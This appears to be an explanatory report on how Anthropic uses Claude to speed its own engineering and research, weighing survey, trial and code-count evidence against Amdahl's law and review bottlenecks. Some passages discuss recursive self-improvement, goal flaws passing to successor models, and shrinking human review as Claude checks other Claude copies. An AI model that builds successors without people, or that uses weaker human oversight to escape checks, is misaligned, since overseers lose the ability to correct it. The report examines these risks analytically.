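# How Anthropic uses Claude to speed its own research and engineering

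## How Claude came to do work inside Anthropic, and why that could feed on itself

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own, and recent ones can also write software and operate other programs. Much of Anthropic's work is writing software, so its staff use Claude in their jobs, including to build the next Claude. If each version helps them build a better one sooner, AI development could accelerate. That also matters outside the company, because Anthropic is one of a few developers working at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached.

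Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Part of the reason, according to a later Fortune profile, was that the seven founders worried OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products over keeping AI from endangering humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

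Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about powerful AI would build it at all. The company argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need to work with such models to study the most important problems. Anthropic also acknowledged that research done for safety's sake could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. At the time, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The trade-off between studying powerful models and hastening their arrival matters more when Anthropic uses Claude to build Claude faster.

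### What it takes to build a frontier model

The work falls into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the model's training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next. Both depend on compute, the computing power used for experiments, training runs and finished models. Researchers usually test a promising change to the training method on a small model first, because a full training run is far too expensive for an untested idea.

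Engineers keep the source files for a company's software in a shared codebase. To change it, an engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. In code review, a colleague or an automated tool checks the edits for mistakes and either approves them or sends them back. The engineer then merges the approved edits into the codebase, where everybody else's work may come to rely on them. Counting merged code is stricter than counting all the code anyone wrote, because it leaves out most throwaway scripts and abandoned attempts. But it still measures only quantity, so it doesn't show how much the code matters.

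### From pasted snippets to agents that direct other agents

In Anthropic's first years, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides what came next into stages. From 2023, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their text editors. Claude had access only to what they pasted in, and they still had to decide where the code went, run it, read the error message and take it back to the chatbot.

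Claude Code removed most of that carrying back and forth. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for a limited group of users. It is an agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the program could search and read a codebase, edit files, write and run tests, and submit the changes, all from the terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. Running the code was the important addition, because an agent that can run a test and revise its edit when the test fails can correct many errors before a person looks at anything. Anthropic told users they were getting the same tools it used "to build and improve Claude".

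The agents then became able to handle longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks that would take a person about four minutes, that a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of an hour and a half, and that a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of twelve hours. By mid-2026 Anthropic's agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, so one person's instruction might start several of them.

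In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the goal, a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, and left the method to Claude. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging option as the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours.

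Research has gone less far in this direction. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to pursue. Research judgement, which means picking problems worth solving and knowing which results to trust, still comes mainly from people. Claude also reviews code, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. One copy of Claude may therefore check a change that another copy wrote, which saves human time but makes the quality of the check depend on the same family of models.

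### How the loop would work inside one company

In 2023, before today's agents existed, Anthropic wrote that using AI in AI research could create feedback loops that make the arrival of very capable systems "especially swift". It thought these loops were already beginning. Code models were making researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles, had reduced the need for people to judge them.

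1. Anthropic trains a new model and gives its own staff access, sometimes before the public has it.
2. Staff hand the model engineering work and experiments, and finish more of both in a month than they could before.
3. Some of the extra experiments turn up real improvements, such as a training method that gets more ability out of the same compute.
4. The next model includes those improvements and arrives sooner, or is better when it arrives, than it would have been.
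5. Staff hand the new model a larger share of the work, including tasks at which the old one failed.

Each step can leak. More code need not mean more experiments, if the experiments are waiting for compute. More experiments need not mean more discoveries, if people choose them badly or have no time to read the results. Engineers know a general form of this problem as Amdahl's law: when only part of a process speeds up, the rest limits the whole. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

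1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three quarters of the time needed to produce a new model went to work that Claude does ten times faster. The whole would then speed up by a factor of about 3.1. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the factor could not pass 4, because the remaining quarter would take as long as ever. Anthropic has already met one such limit: Claude-written code arrived in such volume that human review of it became a bottleneck. To keep the loop accelerating, the company has to go on finding the slow part and speeding that up too.

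One objection is that progress may depend on a few people choosing the right problems, in which case faster execution makes Claude a very good assistant and little more. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is well suited to that kind of work. This answer reasonably supports the view that AI can speed development while people still choose the direction. It gives weaker support to the claim that the gains will compound, since a company can become much more efficient once and then find that compute, or the supply of good ideas, limits its progress again.

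The most extreme form of this feedback loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Today a person sets the goal and judges the outcome, and can stop the work at either stage. Under full recursive self-improvement, people would mostly oversee and verify, and the speed of progress would depend on the available compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient ways to use it. Any flaw in a model's goals could also carry over into the successors it built. The feedback loop can begin without full recursive self-improvement, and can run for years with people still involved.

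### How a speed-up could reach Anthropic's rivals

Rival developers might use Claude themselves. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a coding agent that can work on a bank's software can also work on the software that trains a language model. These rivals would benefit from a new model only after Anthropic released it, so they would lag whenever the company kept it to itself first. Anthropic also has some control, since it decides who may buy access and on what terms.

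Other labs can copy the method without access to Claude. The method is to let an agent read and run the code, give it tests to satisfy, have an automated reviewer check changes to the codebase, and have people set the goals. Anthropic has described much of this in public, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have capable models of their own. A model good enough to make the method worthwhile is harder to copy, and a rival that has one may well have come up with the method independently. A speed-up at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that Anthropic caused it.

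Rivals could also speed up because they fear losing. If they believe Anthropic is pulling ahead, even wrongly, they might buy more compute, automate more of their own research or cut short their safety testing. In 2023 Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic faces the same pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share filing to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is one commentator's interpretation, but a competitor who shared it would have good reason to hurry.

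### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has tried to define when automating AI research becomes dangerous. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for this. In the version in force since 8 July 2026, a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to determine that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. A model that could do all of their work at twenty times the cost would not qualify. Anthropic would not have to dismiss anyone to meet the threshold, because the test concerns what the models could do.

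The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capability to progress at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and in a way that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

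Doubling here means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency (how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute), for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because yearly gains multiply, a year at the doubled rate has to bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. An earlier version could be read as meaning doubled productivity, so Anthropic (2026) changed the wording in April to rule that out.

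Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dry up, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might go on cancelling out. A model can therefore contribute a great deal to the company's research and still fall short of the threshold. The company says that it means to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In early November 2026 Anthropic held that no existing model had crossed the threshold but that one might soon, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on its amended prospectus.

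The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic can most easily count code, finished tasks and its employees' estimates of the time they save. How large is the speed-up once review, compute and human judgement are accounted for? Does each better model add more to the pace than the one before, or does the company speed up once and then stay at the new pace? If rivals are speeding up too, how much of that comes from Claude or Anthropic's example, and how much would have happened anyway?

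## The August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how much Claude was helping them. It also interviewed 53 of them at length and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August that year. Anthropic published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic 2025). The best models staff had during the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the findings predate the more capable agents of 2026.

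Anthropic posted the survey in several channels of Slack, a workplace messaging program, and got 68 responses. It also picked 20 teams from across research and product work and messaged 207 people in them directly, and 64 of them replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond.

### More output in slightly less time

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures were 28% and 20% a year earlier. People who used Claude more reported larger gains, and 14% said it had more than doubled their productivity.

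These figures come from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which offered answers in bands, such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The top band covered anything above 100%, so an employee working three times as fast would choose the same answer as one working ten times as fast. The average therefore depends on the number Anthropic assigned to each band, especially the top one.

Most of the gain came as extra output. Anthropic asked about time and output separately for each kind of task, such as debugging. For almost every kind, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some people, though, spent significantly more time on a task when they used Claude. They generally said they had to clean up Claude's code, or that it took effort to understand code they hadn't written. Others had kept working on a problem they would once have abandoned.

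When Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. The company said this roughly corroborated the self-rated gain of 50%. But engineers decide how large a pull request is, so if Claude leads them to submit smaller changes more often, the count rises without any more work getting done. There was also no comparison group, so other changes at Anthropic in the same months could have contributed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, rated both figures as weak evidence of an objective gain.

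### Work that nobody would have done without Claude

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They mentioned interactive data dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this is roughly a sixth of all their work. In the August transcripts, 8.6% of tasks fixed what staff called "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally leave alone.

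Extra work of this kind makes productivity uplift hard to interpret. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on tasks people already did, uplift on new tasks, and the change in the value of their work, and shows that these can differ substantially. Suppose Claude helps an engineer build a dashboard in one hour instead of the ten it would have taken by hand. The engineer is ten times faster at that task. But if the engineer would never have spent ten hours on a dashboard, the dashboard was worth less than ten hours of ordinary work, and perhaps little more than the hour it took.

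Some of the extra work was research, which matters more for the feedback loop. The pre-training team, which works on the first and largest stage of Claude's training, used Claude Code mostly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of this was running extra experiments. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to a problem. The researcher said this was more like having "a million horses" than the faster car people usually imagine when they think of a better model. So by mid-2025 Claude was already helping Anthropic run more experiments for the next Claude. Anthropic did not report how many experiments Claude added or whether any of them improved a model.

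### What changed in the transcripts

Anthropic used the transcripts to check the survey against what people actually did. It compared sessions from February 2025 with sessions from August.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
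| Share of transcripts that involved new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share that involved code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

By August, Claude was making more than twice as many tool calls in a row, such as editing a file or running a command, than in February, and employees were sending a third fewer messages. Their tasks had also become somewhat harder on Anthropic's scale, where 1 meant a basic edit and 5 meant weeks or months of expert work. A typical task at the February average was fixing an error in loading a piece of Python code. At the August average, it was building and tuning a caching system, which stores data for quick reuse.

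These figures support the claim that staff were giving Claude longer and harder tasks. They don't measure how much more work got done, because Anthropic's sample of transcripts preserved only the proportions between kinds of task. The number of sessions involving new features rose about 2.6 times if staff ran the same number of sessions in both months, and about 26 times if they ran ten times as many in August. Claude Code was also new in February 2025, so part of the change may come from people learning what the tool could do.

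### What staff delegated, and the paradox of supervision

Although respondents used Claude in most of their work, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. This was the lowest band in the questionnaire, so it includes people who could delegate nothing. Respondents may also have differed on whether "fully delegate" covers work that needs a light check.

In the interviews, people said they gave Claude tasks that were self-contained, repetitive or easy to check, and code whose quality mattered little, such as a throwaway script for an experiment. Many also used it for simple problems in areas they didn't know well. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They kept high-level design and decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, and they reported the smallest gains in design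 and planning. They also kept some small jobs. One engineer described a "cold start problem", in which explaining to Claude how the team's codebase worked could take longer than doing the task.

Anthropic's staff were trusting Claude with more work as they gained experience with it. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. This growing reliance raised a problem that the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires being able to spot its mistakes. People learn to do that largely by writing and debugging code themselves, which they do less once Claude takes over.

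The interviews suggest how this could happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation, even when most of it is irrelevant to the bug. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn as much about the system. Experience matters most when a bad answer looks good, as when Claude gave a security engineer a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would have recognised. One senior engineer felt protected by having learned to program "the hard way", but thought that a junior person would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Another had noticed that junior colleagues came with fewer questions because they now asked Claude.

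Not everyone at Anthropic was worried. One engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if they were ever needed, and another said that talk of getting "rusty" assumes programming will one day go back to how it was. These are reasonable answers to the worry about careers, but they don't address the worry about oversight, because the company needs people who can check Claude's work now. Some engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so it has evidence that staff were concerned about a decline but no measurement of one.

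### Why the self-ratings are weak evidence

Anthropic asked respondents for their names in the first question, so employees knew their employer could see who had said what about the usefulness of its main product. Anthropic acknowledged that some may have exaggerated. People with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents gave the figures for a year earlier from memory, so the rise from 20% to 50% is less reliable than the 50% figure. Anthropic recommended anonymous surveys and better-tested measures for future research, and the same caution applies to the staff poll it ran in March 2026.

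Even anonymous estimates of a speed-up could be wrong, because people have to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which they never observed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how well people make that comparison. In a randomised trial for METR, they paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

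Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces, as they could in a count of pull requests. The trial measured

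*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative result would mean that AI saved time. The researchers also adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (*S* = +19%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect but were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both conditions. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

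METR (2025) considered its finding that people are bad at estimating their speed-up much more robust than its finding that AI slows developers down. With so few developers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown and concluded that the data were compatible with large effects in either direction.

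People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which people finished a short, standard programming task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Still, across the studies in *Vibe Coding*, the largest gains mostly come from reports by users and vendors, and the smallest from independent measurement. In a survey METR (2026) ran that spring, its own staff, who knew about the gap between estimated and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic's 50% could therefore be too high or too low, though too high seems more likely.

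### Anthropic's reply, and METR's later studies

METR had linked the slowdown in its trial to large, complex codebases and to developers' unwritten knowledge. Anthropic replied in its December report that its own staff kept much the same kind of work away from Claude. It said their gains might reflect skill in choosing what to delegate, which the METR trial did not account for.

That is only partly right. Like Anthropic's staff, developers in the trial could choose not to use AI on tasks where they expected it not to help. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, the developers used it on more than four-fifths of the tasks where it was allowed. Anthropic's staff did have newer models and probably more practice, since fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before. These differences make a real gain at Anthropic more plausible, but they don't show that its employees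 could tell how large the gain was.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, the month of Anthropic's survey, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

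The researchers considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

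In February, METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treated them as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain, partly because Anthropic had found that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. People also spend only part of the day coding. Somebody who works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four more is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. The person with the highest ratio typically had more than two agents running at once, and a trial that times one task after another could miss some of the gain from working in parallel.

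People are reluctant to work without AI, so METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave every participant an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so the task was close to what Anthropic's own engineers do. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on this one task. Because everyone used AI, the pilot doesn't measure how much faster either model makes people than working without it.

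## The 2026 code figures: four-fifths of merged code and eight times the output

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic gave two figures from records of merged code, which don't depend on anyone guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, and engineers were merging about eight times as many lines as they had before coding agents. Claude's share could have reached 80% without any increase in output if it had only typed code that engineers would otherwise have typed themselves.

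### How Anthropic counts Claude's share

Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic calculates the share as the fraction of all lines merged to production, the software the company runs, that it can trace to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the tracing misses some of the code Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include files generated automatically by other programs rather than written by people.

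Anthropic's executives have publicly estimated the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. A higher figure is plausible under this wider definition, since staff told Anthropic in 2025 that throwaway code was among the work they most readily left to Claude.

News coverage mixed the two up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both reported on the same essay. In October, after Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the French trade publication LeMagIT covered the filing under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). Executives had been giving that number since before June, so the headline is not evidence that Claude's share of merged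 code rose over the summer.

Anthropic's 80% figure covers its whole codebase, although headlines about Claude writing "its own code" also suggest that the code is all for building Claude. Anthropic sells apps and a programming interface, which need a great deal of software unrelated to training a model. It did not say how much of the code Claude wrote was for training and research.

### Eight times the lines

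Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents became able to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

Anthropic measures the eightfold rise against 2024 in the body of the essay, but in the introduction it says that engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". The two baselines can't both give exactly eight, because output was already rising in 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold rise over the five-year average. An average can also be higher than the typical engineer's output if a few people merge very large amounts of code.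 Eight is therefore a rough figure, though neither issue changes the overall picture much.

Claude's 80% share of merged code is roughly consistent with the eightfold growth in output. If engineers still wrote as many lines as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%. Some engineers now write much less by hand, and one employee told colleagues they hadn't written any code for about five months. So Anthropic is probably right that its 80% figure is low.

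Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. A program can be longer than it needs to be, and some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done by hand. One common reason to distrust line counts is that people start producing whatever their employer measures, but Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

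### Is the code any good?

Anthropic has a Claude model review each Claude Code session and count it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026. It had risen 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of around 26% in late 2025. Repairing the training jobs, which took Claude two hours, was one of these tasks. Anthropic says the repair would normally take two to three days.

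A rise that large is hard to explain away, but the 76% figure is less solid. An engineer who unknowingly accepts faulty code leaves the same kind of transcript as one who got correct code. The judge may also miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Anthropic says that changes in the mix of tasks can move the rates in the short term. The company also reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less for a year. Claude's improvement would explain that decline, but some of it could also come from staff trusting Claude more and checking it less.

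In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix, which is believable for tracking down bugs in other people's code. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of ordinary work.

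According to the essay, staff do not fully agree on whether Claude's code is as easy to understand and build on as a colleague's. Many believe it was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. A highlighted summary in the essay omits this disagreement and states parity as fact. Anthropic offered no blind comparison, in which engineers would rate code without knowing who wrote it, so the claim rests on opinion.

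Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users, had it reviewed every change. That is a real gain, because these bugs had got past some very good engineers. But Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which take engineers time to check. The company also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had made, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes made by another copy of Claude, which is now the more common situation.

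### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Writing code is only part of producing software. In Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the consulting firm Bain puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work. The rest is understanding what to build, reviewing, debugging, documentation and meetings. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only the coding. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole becomes

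1 / (0.7 + 0.3/8) ≈ 1.36

times faster. In a ten-hour job, the three hours of coding shrink to about 22 minutes and the other seven hours stay as they were. Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would go only 1.43 times faster. At the ends of Bain's range, an eightfold speed-up of coding gives 1.28 and 1.44. To make the whole job four times faster, Claude would have to speed up about 86% of it eightfold.

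Anthropic's real gain could be lower or higher than 1.36. The calculation overstates the gain by treating eight times as many lines as if each line took an eighth of the time to write. It also understates the gain, because Claude debugs, tests, writes documentation and reviews code as well, and so speeds up much more than 30% of the work.

Review is a harder problem than Amdahl's law suggests. The law assumes that the remaining work on each job stays the same, but the amount of code to review grows with the amount written. If a team merges eight times as many lines and reads each one as carefully as before, an hour of review becomes eight. Anthropic ran into this bottleneck, and it also had far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it could pursue. The company expects that once Claude's code is as good as its employees' code, people will stop writing code and review it instead, which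 would make the review bottleneck worse.

A company in this position can hire more reviewers, slow down, read less carefully or leave more of the reading to machines. Anthropic has made machine review routine, but it hasn't published figures on how much of its code a person still reads.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for another company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools, and Claude Code soon became the main one. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

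By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the announcement. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI, at the level of use reached by April 2026, multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. A separate month-by-month estimate put the multiple at about 1.5 after three months of use and about 2 after nine.

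By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. That share is higher than Anthropic's, yet the number of pull requests at most doubled, so the share of AI-written code is a poor basis for inferring the increase in output. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.2 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests by the same method, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. This is some evidence that developers weren't splitting their work to hit the target. It also suggests that a measure based on lines, like Anthropic's, will tend to show a bigger gain than one based on finished changes.

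Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled across the company while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less when they did review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer dropped from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

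The study by He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-authored changes were followed by bug fixes no more often than by new features. But these measures would miss slow damage, such as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The size of the productivity gain is also uncertain, because developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI. Estimates of the average gain from adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, the researchers think their results are closer to an upper limit than to what a normal company should expect. In codebases from before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

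Whether better models brought bigger gains matters for the feedback loop. Three Claude models came out during the study, and output rose after each release. But when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found an effect just as large. Developers were using AI more every month, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that growing use from the effect of better models with the data they had.

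### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra code through to product release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is built. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would already be using AI.

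The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents such as Claude Code work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task away and return with a pull request. The combined effect of adopting all three was very large for lines of code and shrank at almost every later stage:

| What developers produced | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
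|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the baseline, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold figure, but they raised releases by 20%.

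Demirer and colleagues put the difference down to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, it can't make up for it at all. Their estimate was 0.25, which means that AI's output is of limited use without more human effort to go with it. As an illustration, suppose that output *Y* depends equally on AI-written code *C* and human effort *H*. With an elasticity of 0.25,

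*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1 and human effort stays the same, eight times the code gives 1.26 times the output, and a million times the code still gives only about 1.26 times.

The researchers also found more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

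It is debatable how much of this applies to Anthropic. Its eightfold figure counts merged code, which has passed review, while much of the code in the GitHub data may never have been reviewed. The study also leaves out software that companies build only for themselves, and Anthropic builds a lot of it. An unreleased training script can be valuable because it makes an experiment possible. But Anthropic also needs human effort after the code is written, when researchers read the results of an experiment and decide what to do next. If that work is as hard to replace as the work of finishing an app, most of an eightfold rise in code would not carry through to the next model.

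Demirer and colleagues also found that the gains in coding activity followed the timing of major model releases. This favours the view that better models bring further gains, which He and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out within one company. But the further gains were much larger for code than for software releases.

### From counting code to counting who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out, without counting code. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

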